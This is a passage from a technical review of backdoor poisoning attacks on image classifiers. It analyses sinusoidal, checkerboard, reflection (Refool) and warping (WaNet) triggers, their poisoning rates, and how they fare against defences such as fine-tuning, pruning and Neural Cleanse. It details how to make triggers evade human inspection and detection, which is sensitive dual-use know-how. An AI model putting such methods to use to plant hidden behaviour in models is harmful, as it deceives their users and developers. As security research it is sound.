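The margin from the blended-key example, the target's score minus the true class's, shows how a network can detect a signal without changing its prediction. If a clean image has a margin of −6 and the wave adds 4 at a strength of 20, the network still gives the right answer. If the wave's effect grows in proportion to its strength, it adds 8 at a strength of 40, and the prediction changes to the target. Clean-label training does little to raise the wave's contribution from 4 to 7, because the sign in each poisoned image already supports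 the correct label.

At a test strength of 20, the wave was often just one of several pieces of evidence these traffic-sign networks used. This differs from the usual view of a backdoor as an override. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) argue in *UNICORN* that in a successful backdoor, the activations caused by the trigger determine the prediction regardless of the rest of the image. Some of the improvement at higher strengths may also come from strong stripes making the real sign harder to recognise. Barni and colleagues give no figures for an unpoisoned network on the same striped images, which would have separated the two effects.

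### When the target class is rare

Later papers that use the sinusoidal signal often poison a much larger share of the target class. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021), for example, adds it to 80% of the target-class images. A clean-label attacker cannot poison more images than the target class contains, which limits the attack when that class is rare.

Pang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations*, tested this on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes. (The standard CIFAR-100 has 100 classes with 500 training images each.) The largest class has 50 times as many images as the smallest in their CIFAR-10, and 10 times as many in their CIFAR-100. They trained a ResNet-18 and grouped the target classes by size. f was 6 throughout, and the strengths and in-class rates are in the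 2026 supplement to their paper.

| Training set | Δ | In-class rate | Common target | Medium target | Rare target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed CIFAR-10 | 20 | 50% | 90.81% | 84.60% | 41.43% |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-100 | 40 | 80% | 95.54% | 92.18% | 90.10% |

Pang and colleagues attribute the 41.43% to the small number of images available for poisoning. They add that clean-label attacks do even worse on CIFAR-100, where the rare classes are smaller still. The attack of Turner and colleagues reached only 4.56% there, but the wave reached 90.10%, probably because it was twice as strong and was added to a larger share of the class. The supplement describes these settings as necessary for a successful attack. If the largest class kept its 500 images, the smallest had 50, so poisoning 80% of it took 40 images. A strong enough wave can apparently make up for having so few poisoned images,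 although the experiment changed the strength, the in-class rate and the data set together.

A shortage of poisoned images probably doesn't fully explain the CIFAR-10 results either. A network trained on unequal classes also tends to favour the common ones, which makes it less likely to predict a rare target. Logit adjustment is a training method that corrects for this by shifting class scores according to class frequency. It raised the wave's success on rare CIFAR-10 targets from 41.43% to 72.84% and barely changed its success on common targets. That fits the traffic-sign results, where the wave also had to outweigh other evidence. But the attack of Turner and colleagues gained nothing from the adjustment, so the explanation may not extend to other clean-label triggers.

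The sinusoidal trigger was least effective on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate was 56.07% for common target classes and 3.62% for rare ones. The network was pretrained on ImageNet, so it may have recognised the target class well from the start and relied little on the trigger.

### From a chosen wave to a derived checkerboard

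Barni and colleagues chose their signals by judgement and left the search for the best one to future work. *Narcissus* (2022) later computed a trigger by optimisation, which requires poisoning only 0.5% of the target class, or 0.05% of the training set. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead derived a pattern analytically, without training images or a model.

Their starting point is a more general version of the detector above. Let g be a pattern with values between −1 and 1, so that the triggered image is x + Δg, and let C be the covariance matrix of natural images, which describes how pairs of pixels vary together. Any detector that takes a weighted sum of the pixels can be rated by the Fisher discriminant ratio. This is the squared shift that the trigger causes in the sum, divided by the combined variance of the sum over clean and triggered images. For the best possible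 weights the ratio is

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} C^{-1} g$$

If the pixels were independent, this would equal half the square of the ratio ‖v‖/σ calculated for the wave. With real images, a pattern scores highly if it changes the image in a way that natural images rarely vary.

The attacker in this paper has no data from which to estimate C. Yang and colleagues replace its inverse with a general assumption, that neighbouring pixels in natural images tend to be alike. They also require the pattern to be the same in all three colour channels. The quantity to maximise becomes

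$$\lambda \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} (g_i - g_j)^2 + \beta \sum_i g_i^2$$

where i and j now each stand for a whole pixel, the neighbours are those directly beside, above or below, and λ and β are any positive numbers. No squared difference can exceed 4, because g lies between −1 and 1, and no g_i² can exceed 1. A checkerboard of single pixels, alternating between +1 and −1, reaches both limits everywhere, since each square on a checkerboard borders only squares of the other colour. It is therefore the best pattern whatever λ and β are, and the only other solution is the same board with its colours swapped. The squared differences add up to about 8 per pixel for the checkerboard and about 0.6 for the 2019 wave on a 32-pixel image.

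On CIFAR-10, the attack needs very few poisoned images. With a signal strength of Δ = 10 and 20 poisoned images among the 50,000 training images (0.4% of the target class), a ResNet-18 assigned 95.72% of triggered images to the target class. With a single poisoned image, it assigned 74.41%. An unpoisoned network assigned at most 5.20% of images with the same pattern to the target, so the backdoor came from training. On 100 classes of ImageNet, the attack needed many more poisoned images and a stronger signal, reaching a success rate of 83.76% with 520 images (40% of the target class) and Δ = 16.

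Under the same restrictions on CIFAR-10, with 20 images and half its usual strength, the 2019 wave achieved only 0.36%. With 500 poisoned images and its published settings, it reached 92.5% in the same paper, so the lower figure doesn't represent its general performance. The checkerboard still greatly weakens the 2019 conclusion that correct labels require poisoning a large share of the class, because much of that requirement evidently came from the choice of signal.

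It is unclear why a network would learn a trigger from 20 images that it could classify correctly without the trigger. Yang and colleagues also tried a defence that looks for training images with unusually low loss, but the poisoned images had about the same loss as clean ones, or higher. The checkerboard may make these images harder to recognise, so that learning the pattern still reduces the loss. Turner and colleagues produced this effect deliberately, but the experiment doesn't establish that the checkerboard has it.

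The theory also explains less than one would expect from the success rates. Yang and colleagues compared several patterns with 20 poisoned images and Δ = 10. The table's contrast score is the per-pixel sum of squared differences between neighbours, ignoring the image borders.

| Pattern of +1 and −1 | Contrast score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 4 | 4.15% |
| Checkerboard of 2-by-2 blocks | 4 | 33.93% |
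| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 4 | 58.44% |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 4 | 84.01% |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 8 | 95.72% |

The pattern with the highest score also had the highest success rate, but the other four have the same score and their success rates range from 4% to 84%. When Yang and colleagues estimated C from the CIFAR-10 images and allowed each colour channel its own pattern, the resulting trigger had a success rate of only 10.23%. With one pattern for all three channels, the same estimate produced a near-checkerboard that succeeded 93.48% of the time. A pattern that is easy in principle to separate from natural images can therefore still be hard for a network to learn.

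Regularity probably accounts for part of the difference. A small convolutional filter can respond to a checkerboard or stripes across the whole image, but random pixels have no repeating unit for it to match. The comparison of architectures is consistent with this: four convolutional networks reached between 89% and 99% with 20 poisoned images, while a small vision transformer trained from scratch reached 35.77%. The transformer was also about ten percentage points worse on clean images, and Yang and colleagues suggest it had too little data to learn either task well.

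Blurring shows that the convolutional network had learned the differences between adjacent pixels in the pattern. A very light blur left the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 at 95.97%. A somewhat stronger blur, which averages away most of those differences, cut the success rate to 0.67% and lowered clean accuracy by less than two points.

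## Reflections in glass (2020)

The blended key and the wave both look out of place once someone notices them, because a photograph of a traffic sign would not normally contain a faint cartoon or evenly spaced stripes. *Reflection Backdoor* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) proposed a trigger that a viewer could mistake for an ordinary flaw in the photograph. The trigger is a faint reflection of another scene, as if the camera had been behind a window. The attack, called Refool, is clean-label, like that of Barni and colleagues, and the victim trains the model.

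### Adding a second scene

Let x be the clean image, x_R a photograph of some other scene, and k a kernel, which is a small grid of weights. The triggered image is

$$T(x) = x + x_R \otimes k$$

The symbol ⊗ stands for convolution, so each pixel of the reflection is a weighted sum of nearby pixels of x_R. The kernel k contains the weights and therefore controls how strong, blurred or doubled the reflection looks. Liu and colleagues distinguish three cases and draw the parameters at random from the ranges shown.

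| Case | Effect of k on the second scene | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Both scenes in the same focal plane | Multiplies every pixel by α | α from 0.05 to 0.4 |
| Reflection out of focus | Blurs it with a bell-shaped kernel of width σ | σ from 1 to 5 pixels |
| Thick or double glass | Adds two copies, shifted by δ | α from 0.15 to 0.35, δ from 3 to 8 pixels |

The double image arises because light bounces off the pane more than once. Along one row of pixels, with j as the column, the two-pulse kernel gives

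$$(x_R \otimes k)(j) = a_1\, x_R(j) + a_2\, x_R(j-\delta)$$

Suppose the second scene is black except for a bright bar of value 200 in columns 10 to 15, the shift is 4 pixels, and the two copies have weights of 0.3 and 0.2. (Liu and colleagues say only that the copies have different strengths, so these weights are illustrative.) The first copy adds 60 levels to columns 10 to 15, and the second adds 40 to columns 14 to 19. Together they add 60 levels in columns 10 to 13, 100 in columns 14 and 15, and 40 in columns 16 to 19, so the reflection has four edges instead of the bar's two.

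Under this formula, a reflection can only brighten a pixel, whereas a blended key can brighten or darken it. At a strength of 0.2, a reflected pixel of 200 raises an image pixel from 100 to 140, while a blended key pixel of 200 raises it to 120.

Real glass behaves somewhat differently. The widely used model in *Single Image Reflection Removal with Absorption Effect* also weights the scene behind the glass, because the pane absorbs and reflects part of its light. *Removing Reflections from RAW Photos* (2025) confirms that light from the two scenes adds together on the camera's sensor. But ordinary image files store brightness on a curve, commonly with an exponent of 2.2, so two scenes that would each give a pixel value of 100 give about 137 together, not 200. *Single Image Reflection Removal Beyond Linearity* (2019) argues for a non-linear mixture for synthetic reflections, and *SIRR-LMM*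 (2026) says that data sets made by simply blending two images still lack physical realism. Refool's images therefore only approximate reflections, and only tests with real cameras can show whether a real window would set off the backdoor.

### Choosing 200 pictures

The attacker doesn't use the same reflection every time. The candidates are 5,000 photographs from PascalVOC, a public collection of everyday scenes, and the attacker keeps the 200 that work best. Every candidate starts with the same score, and a program then repeats four steps:

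1. Take the 200 pictures with the highest scores (in the first round, 200 random ones).
2. Add each of them as a reflection to one training image.
3. Train a network on the poisoned training set.
4. Add each of the 200 reflections to validation images from outside the target class, and count how many of these the network assigns to the target class. This count is the picture's new score.

All the other candidates receive the median of the updated scores, so a picture that did badly drops out and an untried one takes its place. The networks trained during this process are used only to select pictures. The victim's network is a different one, and the victim's data can be different too, because Liu and colleagues found that a set chosen on one data set also worked on others.

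*Reflection Backdoor* gives two reasons for selecting reflection images. A small reflection may be hard for the network to learn, and a strong one is easy for people to see. The selection score addresses only the first problem, because it doesn't penalise conspicuous reflections.

To poison the victim's data, the attacker picks one of the 200 pictures at random and one of the three types of reflection for each image. The poisoned images therefore share no fixed layout, so a network can't detect the trigger by adding up small changes in known places, as it could with the blended key and the wave.

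### Success on five data sets

Liu and colleagues used three datasets of traffic signs, one of faces (PubFig) and part of ImageNet. The images were 224 or 300 pixels on a side. The network was a ResNet-34 in every row of the table except the last, which used a DenseNet-121. They poisoned 20% of the target class, which was always less than 3.27% of the training set. The table gives attack success rates. The dataset sizes and most of the rates come from their supplement.

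| Data set | Classes | Training images | Patch of Gu and colleagues | Attack of Turner and colleagues | Sinusoid | Reflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (part) | 13 | 4,772 | 24.12% | 78.03% | 73.26% | 91.67% |
| BelgiumTSC | 11 | 3,556 | 11.40% | 46.25% | 51.86% | 85.70% |
| CTSRD | 22 | 2,028 | 25.24% | 63.63% | 57.39% | 91.70% |
| PubFig | 60 | 5,181 | 42.86% | 78.67% | 69.01% | 81.30% |
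| ImageNet (part) | 12 | 12,406 | 15.77% | 55.38% | 63.84% | 82.11% |
| ImageNet (part), DenseNet | 12 | 12,406 | 20.14% | 67.43% | 68.00% | 75.16% |

Reflections came first in every row, although on PubFig the lead over the attack of Turner and colleagues was under three percentage points.

The patch's scores are surprisingly low, since Wang and colleagues had reached 97.40% on the full GTSRB with a patch and wrong labels. The supplement describes the settings for the sinusoid and for the attack of Turner and colleagues, but not for the patch. Most likely, Liu and colleagues kept the correct labels for the patch too, and Turner and colleagues had already found that a patch mostly fails with correct labels. If so, we can learn little from the column about patches as they were used in the BadNets paper.

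The sinusoid was also at a disadvantage because Liu and colleagues kept the published settings of Δ = 20 and f = 6, which give much wider stripes on their large images than on the small ones used by Barni and colleagues. Narrower stripes might have worked better.

The GTSRB network classified 86.30% of clean images correctly, compared with 87.40% without poisoning. With other target classes, the attack success rate stayed between 87.98% and 91.81%, but clean accuracy fell to between 81% and 82% for two of the five targets, a loss of about six points. The paper's claim that the attack causes almost no loss of accuracy fits the headline results better than these results.

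Liu and colleagues also measured how much the triggers change an image, using 500 images from CTSRD. The mean squared change per pixel was 75 for reflections, 202 for the sinusoid and 274 for the attack of Turner and colleagues, though a smaller change isn't necessarily harder to see. The sinusoid's figure agrees with theory, since a sine wave with an amplitude of 20 has a mean square of 200. The reflection figure is harder to reconcile with the formula. It corresponds to a typical change of about 9 levels, whereas a photograph with an average brightness of 110 would add about 22 levels at α = 0.2. Perhaps the chosen pictures were dark, or the program weakened the reflections in a way that the formula leaves out.

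### Taking the trigger out again

Liu and colleagues then assumed a defender who knows what the trigger looks like, removes it from the poisoned training images and trains a new network on the result. They removed the sinusoid by subtracting the wave, and the reflections with an existing reflection-removal program. The last column gives the share of clean images that a network trained without poisoned images gets wrong.

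| Data set | Sinusoid, before and after removal | Reflections, before and after removal | Errors of an unpoisoned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 73.26% → 17.29% | 91.67% → 85.01% | 12.60% |
| BelgiumTSC | 51.86% → 0.88% | 85.70% → 77.78% | 0.11% |
| CTSRD | 57.39% → 6.10% | 91.70% → 83.09% | 2.89% |
| PubFig | 69.01% → 8.34% | 81.30% → 68.42% | 8.69% |
| ImageNet | 63.84% → 8.45% | 82.11% → 36.93% | 8.22% |
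| ImageNet, DenseNet | 68.00% → 7.37% | 75.16% → 28.07% | 6.99% |

The two removals aren't comparable, although the backdoor seems to persist far more strongly with reflections than with the wave. Subtracting a known wave restores the original image almost exactly, so the new network trains on practically clean data. A program that has to estimate the reflection from a single picture inevitably leaves some of it behind, and the new network can learn the backdoor again from what remains. The test therefore mostly measures how well the program removes reflections.

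ImageNet is the exception, with a drop of 45 points or more. Liu and colleagues suspect that the natural noise in ImageNet photographs weakens every kind of trigger, and they suggest using a stronger reflection. Or the removal program may work better on ordinary photographs than on close-ups of traffic signs.

### What counted as a success

The last column of the table raises a doubt about the measurements. With the wave removed, the success rates on PubFig and ImageNet nearly matched the ordinary error rates. PubFig has 60 classes, so a clean network that gets 8.69% of the faces wrong would spread those errors over many people, and only about 0.15% of the faces would be labeled as the target person by chance. A success rate of 8.34% makes more sense if every wrong answer counted as a success.

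Liu and colleagues define the attack success rate in the usual way, but in the instructions for their published code it is 1 − r, where r is the accuracy on images with reflections. This formula counts every error as a success, whichever class the network chose.

A test with image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from small pieces of other images, points the same way. It ruined the network's performance on clean images, where accuracy fell from 86.30% to 11.35%. The attack success rate after quilting was 89.09%, almost exactly the 88.65% of clean images that the network now got wrong. Whatever the measure was, this result can't show that the backdoor survived. (JPEG compression and two other kinds of denoising kept clean accuracy above 85% and left the attack success rate at about 90%.)

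This matters more for reflections than for most triggers, because reflections can mislead even an unpoisoned network. The supplement shows a photograph of a black bear, with a natural reflection, that a classifier labeled a rocking chair with 82% confidence. A control that tested an unpoisoned network on the same reflected images would have separated the effect of the poisoning from that of the reflections.

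The backdoor probably still causes most of the effect. In the code's sample results, which cover four true classes of GTSRB, the error rate was 3% to 15% without reflections and 88% to 98% with them. Reflections that change a typical pixel by 9 levels should not raise an ordinary network's error rate that much. The removal test also gives a rough limit on the effect of reflections alone. The DenseNet trained on cleaned ImageNet pictures had a success rate of 28.07%, so if its test images still carried reflections, they misled a nearly clean network in at most about a quarter of cases. The exact rates are less reliable, partly because, according to the code's instructions, results vary with the starting weights and the optimisation method.

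### Whether the backdoor lasts

Fine-tuning and pruning are better tests of durability because they start from the network that has already learned the trigger. Liu and colleagues concluded that such defences easily erase the earlier clean-label triggers but not reflections. Two later groups ran the attack again and got different results. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, used the published Refool code, and their paper shares an author with the Refool paper. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, tested both types of trigger on the same data. Both groups used small 16-layer networks and gave the defender 5% of the clean training data.

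| Test | Trigger and data set | Before | After fine-tuning | After fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Lyu and colleagues | Reflections, GTSRB | 95.16% | 14.38% | 63.49% |
| Li, Lyu and colleagues | Sinusoid, CIFAR-10 | 99.91% | 9.18% | 74.26% |
| Xia and colleagues | Reflections, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 5.96% | not tested |
| Xia and colleagues | Sinusoid, CIFAR-10 | 99.98% | 9.12% | not tested |

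The attack's success replicated well in experiments by Li, Lyu and colleagues, but its durability did not. Ordinary fine-tuning erased the reflection backdoor about as thoroughly as the one triggered by a sinusoidal signal, and lowered clean accuracy by roughly two points. Fine-pruning was less effective, but reflections were not unusually resistant to it. A small checkerboard patch kept 99.73% of its success after fine-pruning, and a blended noise pattern kept 93.62%. Li, Lyu and colleagues suspect that the last convolutional layer of their network has so few neurons that most of them serve both the backdoor and normal recognition, which makes pruning hard for any trigger.

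The networks, image sizes and poisoning rates differ from those used in 2020, so the backdoor may have been more persistent in the original experiments. But these results contradict a general claim that reflections are hard to erase.

Later studies that cite Refool do not all use the same trigger. In *TrojanZoo*, a test platform for backdoors, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe the trigger as the reflection of one clean image chosen from a pool, which would make it a fixed pattern again. The version in BackdoorBench reads a folder of preselected pictures and has a setting for changing the labels. In *BadRefSR*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the trigger to networks that sharpen an image using a second, reference picture. When the reference picture contained reflections, the network was supposed to output an image of the attacker's choice. It often did, but at low poisoning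 rates it failed to do so for some triggered inputs.

### What the poisoned images have in common

Liu and colleagues describe the reflection as a natural trigger, but a trigger works best when clean images lack it. If reflections were common in the training data, they would occur in every class, and the network would have learned that they do not predict the label. The fact that reflections occur in real photographs therefore may not explain why networks learn the trigger readily.

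The network probably did not memorise the 200 pictures one by one. CTSRD has 2,028 training images, and less than 3.27% of them, at most 66, carried a reflection. Each poisoned image carried one picture, so at least 134 of the 200 never appeared in the victim's training set. If the test images drew evenly on all 200, no more than a third of them had a reflection the network had seen in training. The success rate was 91.70%, so even if every familiar reflection worked, about 88% of the unfamiliar ones must have worked too. The doubt about what counted as a success applies here as well, but memorisation alone could explain the result only if a very large number of the recorded successes were not real.

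So the network probably learned something that many reflections share. When each poisoned image contains a different reflection, the content of any one reflection doesn't help the network predict the label, and training favours features that the reflections have in common.

The network could recognize the trigger partly by brightness, since the formula always adds light. Brightness alone is unlikely to be enough, because traffic signs appear in both sun and shade, and a network that assigned every bright image to the target class would lose accuracy on clean images. A more specific sign is the shortage of truly black pixels, since the added light also brightens the darkest parts of a picture. The network could also detect a second layer of edges that don't belong to the object. Sharp and doubled reflections have these edges, but a strongly blurred one has lost most of them, so the network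 may rely on both cues to different degrees.

Some evidence for the role of edges comes from mixup, a training method that blends random pairs of training images along with their labels, so every mixed image contains edges from a second scene. In tests by Li, Lyu and colleagues, mixup reduced the success rate of reflections from 95.16% to 8.76%, but a blended noise pattern still succeeded 99.11% of the time. Cutout, which blanks out small squares, left reflections at 91.86%. The researchers interpret this to mean that such methods remove a backdoor only when the altered images resemble the trigger.

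This evidence is suggestive at best. Fine-tuning in the same study's standard set-up had already reduced the reflection attack's success rate to 14.38%, so mixup may have added little. The 8.76% figure also appears in the paper as the result of a different defence against reflections, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. When Liu and colleagues used mixup while training on the poisoned data, the success rate fell only from 91.67% to 87.08%. The poisoned images were still in the training data and continued to link reflections to the target class.

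The Grad-CAM maps can't show which of these cues the model uses. Liu and colleagues show maps for one face and one traffic sign, with three different triggers on each. A reflection lies over the object as well as the background, so a hot spot on the sign could come from either the sign or the reflection.

Testing reflections from outside the selected set would be more informative. Liu and colleagues define their success rate only for the 200 chosen pictures, all of which had already worked on another backdoored network. If the network has learned a cue as general as added light or stray edges, it should also respond to many of the 4,800 rejected pictures and to reflections in an ordinary shop window. The backdoor would then be easier to set off than the attacker intended, and a victim might discover it by accident.

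## Warping fields (2021)

Blended keys, waves and reflections all add content to a photograph. Nguyen and Tran argue that this makes the triggers noticeable, because people are good at spotting things that do not belong in a picture. Their attack, WaNet, instead bends the whole image very slightly by moving the existing pixels a fraction of their width. The attack is dirty-label, and the attacker controls the training.

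### Thirty-two random numbers

A warping field M contains two numbers for every pixel position: a vertical shift M₁ and a horizontal shift M₂. The triggered image takes its value at row i and column j from the shifted position in the original:

$$T(x)(i,j) = x\big(i + M_1(i,j),\; j + M_2(i,j)\big)$$

Nguyen and Tran rejected the simplest distortions, such as tilting or stretching the whole picture. A photographer produces the same effect by moving the camera, so a triggered image could be identical to a clean photograph from another angle. They chose an elastic warp instead, which bends different parts of the image in different directions but varies smoothly between them. The attacker constructs it in five steps:

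1. Place a grid of k by k control points evenly over the image, and draw a random vertical and horizontal shift between −1 and 1 for each point.
2. Divide all these numbers by their mean absolute value, so that the average shift has size 1.
3. Multiply them by a strength s.
4. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image with bicubic interpolation, which fits smooth curves between the control points.
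5. Clip the result so that no pixel takes its value from outside the image.

If P stands for the random numbers, ↑ for the enlargement and φ for the clipping, the field is

$$M = \phi\left(\uparrow\left(s\,\frac{P}{\operatorname{mean}|P|}\right)\right)$$

The main experiments use k = 4 and s = 0.5, so 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 numbers determine the entire field. The attacker draws them once and applies the same field to every image, in training and later.

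### How far the pixels move

The formula leaves the unit of s open. A script for training WaNet networks in RUSSS's *FeatureRE* (2022), the code for a later backdoor detector, supplies it and appears to follow the original program. The script divides the field by the image height and adds the result to coordinates that run from −1 at one edge to 1 at the other. It uses the setting that, according to the documentation of ONNX's *GridSample*, puts −1 and 1 at the centres of the outermost pixels. In an image 32 pixels wide, those centres are 31 pixels apart, so one unit is 15.5 pixels. The average shift at the control points, in each direction, is therefore

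$$\frac{0.5}{32} \times \frac{31}{2} \approx 0.24 \text{ pixels}$$

The largest possible shift is typically about twice the average, or just under half a pixel. The control points are about ten pixels apart, and the shifts of neighbouring points differ by about a third of a pixel on average. A straight edge therefore shifts sideways by roughly a third of a pixel over ten pixels.

Because the script divides by the image height, the average shift is close to s/2 pixels at any image size. With s = 0.5, images 32 and 224 pixels wide both shift by about a quarter of a pixel, so the shift relative to image width is seven times smaller in the larger image. The stripes of the sinusoidal signal, by contrast, widen in proportion to the image.

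### Why moving pixels leaves traces

An image has no values between its pixels, so a program has to estimate them. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four pixels around the sampling point. If the shift is purely horizontal and has size d, between 0 and 1, only two pixels matter:

$$x'(j) = (1-d)\,x(j) + d\,x(j+1) = x(j) + d\,\big(x(j+1) - x(j)\big)$$

A pixel changes by the shift, d, times the difference between its neighbour's value and its own. With d = 0.25, a pixel of 100 next to one of 140 becomes 110, and a pixel of 140 next to one of 100 becomes 130. A patch of even sky does not change. The direction in which a warp changes a given pixel therefore depends on the picture, whereas a key or a wave pushes it in a fixed direction. Because the warp's changes largely cancel over many pictures, the weighted sum that picks out a wave would be of little use for detecting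 a warp.

The averaging has a more regular effect on fine detail. The finest pattern that an image can contain is a row of pixels that are alternately lighter and darker than their mean m, by an amount a:

$$x(j) = m + a(-1)^j$$

Inserting this into the formula for x′ gives

$$x'(j) = m + (1-2d)\,a(-1)^j$$

At d = 0.25, the contrast falls to half, so columns of 100 and 200 become 125 and 175. At d = 0.5, the pattern disappears. A shift by a whole pixel would leave the contrast intact, because each pixel would take its neighbour's value. Coarser detail loses less contrast. At d = 0.25, a wave that repeats every four pixels keeps 79% of its contrast, and one that repeats every eight pixels keeps 94%.

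Warping blurs every image slightly and unevenly. Fine detail survives where the field's displacement is close to zero and fades where it approaches half a pixel, and these places are the same in every triggered image. A network could detect the trigger from the way the image bends, the pattern of blurred and sharp areas, or the overall loss of sharpness, which almost any other warp of the same strength would also cause.

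### A shortcut to the trigger

Nguyen and Tran first trained their networks in the usual way, with a share of the images warped and relabelled. Clean accuracy and the attack success rate were high, but Neural Cleanse identified the networks as backdoored. For a clean CIFAR-10 network, the smallest patch that caused other images to be classified as "airplane" was large and looked like an airplane, whereas for the backdoored network it consisted of a few scattered points. They concluded that the network had learned pixel-level artifacts of the warping rather than the warp itself.

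In this experiment, the attacker meant the network to learn the warping field, but it apparently learned the artifacts left by the warping program instead. As long as only poisoned images have gone through that program, the artifacts predict the target label just as well as the field does, and nothing in the loss function favours the field, which is harder to learn. In the blended attack, the network could similarly have relied on the washed-out look of the poisoned images, but it learned something about the key, since wrong keys failed.

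The evidence for this is indirect. The patch that Neural Cleanse finds may differ from the cue the network uses on a warped image, and Nguyen and Tran do not say what the artifacts are. Lost sharpness is an obvious candidate, but the scattered points in the patch add fine detail to a picture, so they don't directly imitate softness. The training procedure also rotated images at random. If the rotation used interpolation, the clean images were somewhat soft too, and the network would have needed a more specific cue than softness. Nguyen and Tran say in the notes to their code that Neural Cleanse is unstable and that its score can vary between runs. However, they found the same sparse patterns on MNIST and GTSRB, and for a second target class.

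Nguyen and Tran's remedy was to add a third kind of training image, which they call the noise mode. These images, 20% of the total, received the attacker's field plus a fresh random shift at every pixel, and kept their correct labels. Another 10% received only the attacker's field and were given the target label, while the remaining 70% stayed clean. In the FeatureRE script, the random shift is at most 0.48 pixels in each direction and 0.24 on average, so it is about as large as the warp itself.

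Interpolation traces no longer predict the target class after this change, because twice as many images have such traces and a correct label. Neural Cleanse again found large patches for the new networks, similar to those of clean networks. The attack still worked, so these networks had learned to distinguish the intended warp from a disturbed version of it. In this small, controlled experiment, as with shortcuts in general, high accuracy did not show which cue the network had learned, and removing the correlation between the easy cue and the label changed what it learned.

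In their conference slides for VinAI Research, Nguyen and Tran say the noise mode is meant to "guarantee the uniqueness of warping field". Their test supports a weaker claim. A jittered field is the attacker's field plus irregular shifts from one pixel to the next, so on a large scale a jittered image bends in the same way as a triggered one. A network could pass the test by choosing the target class whenever an image is soft but not jagged, and it would then also respond to many other smooth fields. Ruling this out would require applying different smooth fields of equal strength to images and counting how often the trained network chose the target class.

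### Results on four data sets

Nguyen and Tran tested the all-to-one attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CelebA. CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of faces, each labelled for 40 attributes. They combined three of these attributes (heavy makeup, slightly open mouth and smile) into eight classes. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and versions of ResNet-18 for the other three data sets. The last column gives the accuracy on images with jittered fields, which the network should classify correctly.

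| Data set | Image width | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy with jittered fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 pixels | 99.52% | 99.86% | 98.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 pixels | 94.15% | 99.55% | 93.55% |
| GTSRB | 32 pixels | 98.97% | 98.78% | 98.01% |
| CelebA | 64 pixels | 78.99% | 99.33% | 76.74% |

The trigger works almost every time, even on CelebA, where the network gets about a fifth of the clean faces wrong. This is less surprising than it looks. The clean task asks for fine judgements, such as whether a mouth is slightly open, and the backdoor only asks whether the warp is present. (The notes to the published code give slightly different figures for GTSRB, 98.87% and 99.33%.)

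The result varies little with the random choice of the 32 numbers. Across eight random fields on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate averaged 99.40%, with a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points, and clean accuracy averaged 94.42%. The attack also succeeded in an all-to-all version and in a test with photographs of a screen.

Nguyen and Tran then varied k and s on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate was lower with a coarse grid or a weak field, rose gradually as either number increased, and levelled off near 100%. Clean accuracy hardly changed. They attribute the failures to warped images that are almost identical to the originals. The network cannot tell such images apart, so the changed labels have the same effect as ordinary labelling mistakes. Only a tenth of the images have changed labels, so the network learns the correct ones instead.

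The effect of k is harder to explain by the loss of sharpness alone, since the average shift at the control points doesn't change with k. A finer grid makes the shifts vary over shorter distances, which bends edges more sharply. The networks may use this bending to some extent, but a finer grid also rearranges the soft and sharp areas. The distortion was almost invisible in the paper's sample images when k was below 6 and s below 0.75, and the main setting lies well inside that range.

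### What people noticed

Nguyen and Tran tested how well 40 people could spot five kinds of trigger. They picked 25 traffic signs from GTSRB at random, made a triggered copy of each and mixed the copies with the originals. Every participant learned how the trigger worked and what it looked like, then judged whether each of the 50 images was genuine. This gave 2,000 answers for each kind of trigger. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers.

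| Trigger | Triggered images taken for genuine | Genuine images taken for triggered | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Blended pattern | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| Sinusoidal signal | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Reflection | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Warping field | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% |

Warps were much harder to spot than anything else in the test, but "imperceptible" in the paper's title is too strong for people who know what to look for. Participants called 61.4% of the warped images and 17.4% of the genuine ones "triggered". The two rates would have been equal if they had been unable to see the warp. Nguyen and Tran report that the two most recognisable cases were a round sign that was not quite round and a sign with a slightly curved right edge. A warp is probably more conspicuous on a traffic sign than on a dog or a tree because people know the sign's exact shape.

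The other three whole-image triggers passed for genuine less often than the patch. Participants recognised 97.3% of the images with a sinusoidal signal, which Barni and colleagues had judged almost invisible, and 97.7% of those with reflections. However, the participants who judged the reflections also wrongly suspected 13.1% of the genuine signs, some of which may have had real glare or haze. A reflection may therefore look plausible to someone who expects nothing unusual, but this test did not measure that.

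The ranking also depends on the strength of each trigger. Chen and colleagues planted a backdoor by blending a key into the training images at a ratio of only 0.02, and people would surely have missed that key more than 1.4% of the time. The 1,000 answers about each type of triggered image come from only 25 pictures, so a different choice of signs could shift the percentages.

### With and without control of training

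WaNet exploits the attacker's control over training. The FeatureRE script warps a new selection of images in every batch, so the poisoned images change from one pass through the data to the next. If a tenth of the images are warped in each pass, an image has a 99.5% chance of being warped at least once in 50 passes. The network therefore sees nearly every training image both clean with its own label and warped with the target label. Since the content is the same in both versions, only the warp can explain the difference in labels. The script also generates new jitter each time. BackdoorBench's *attack.Wanet* works the same way and sets the share of poisoned images for each batch.

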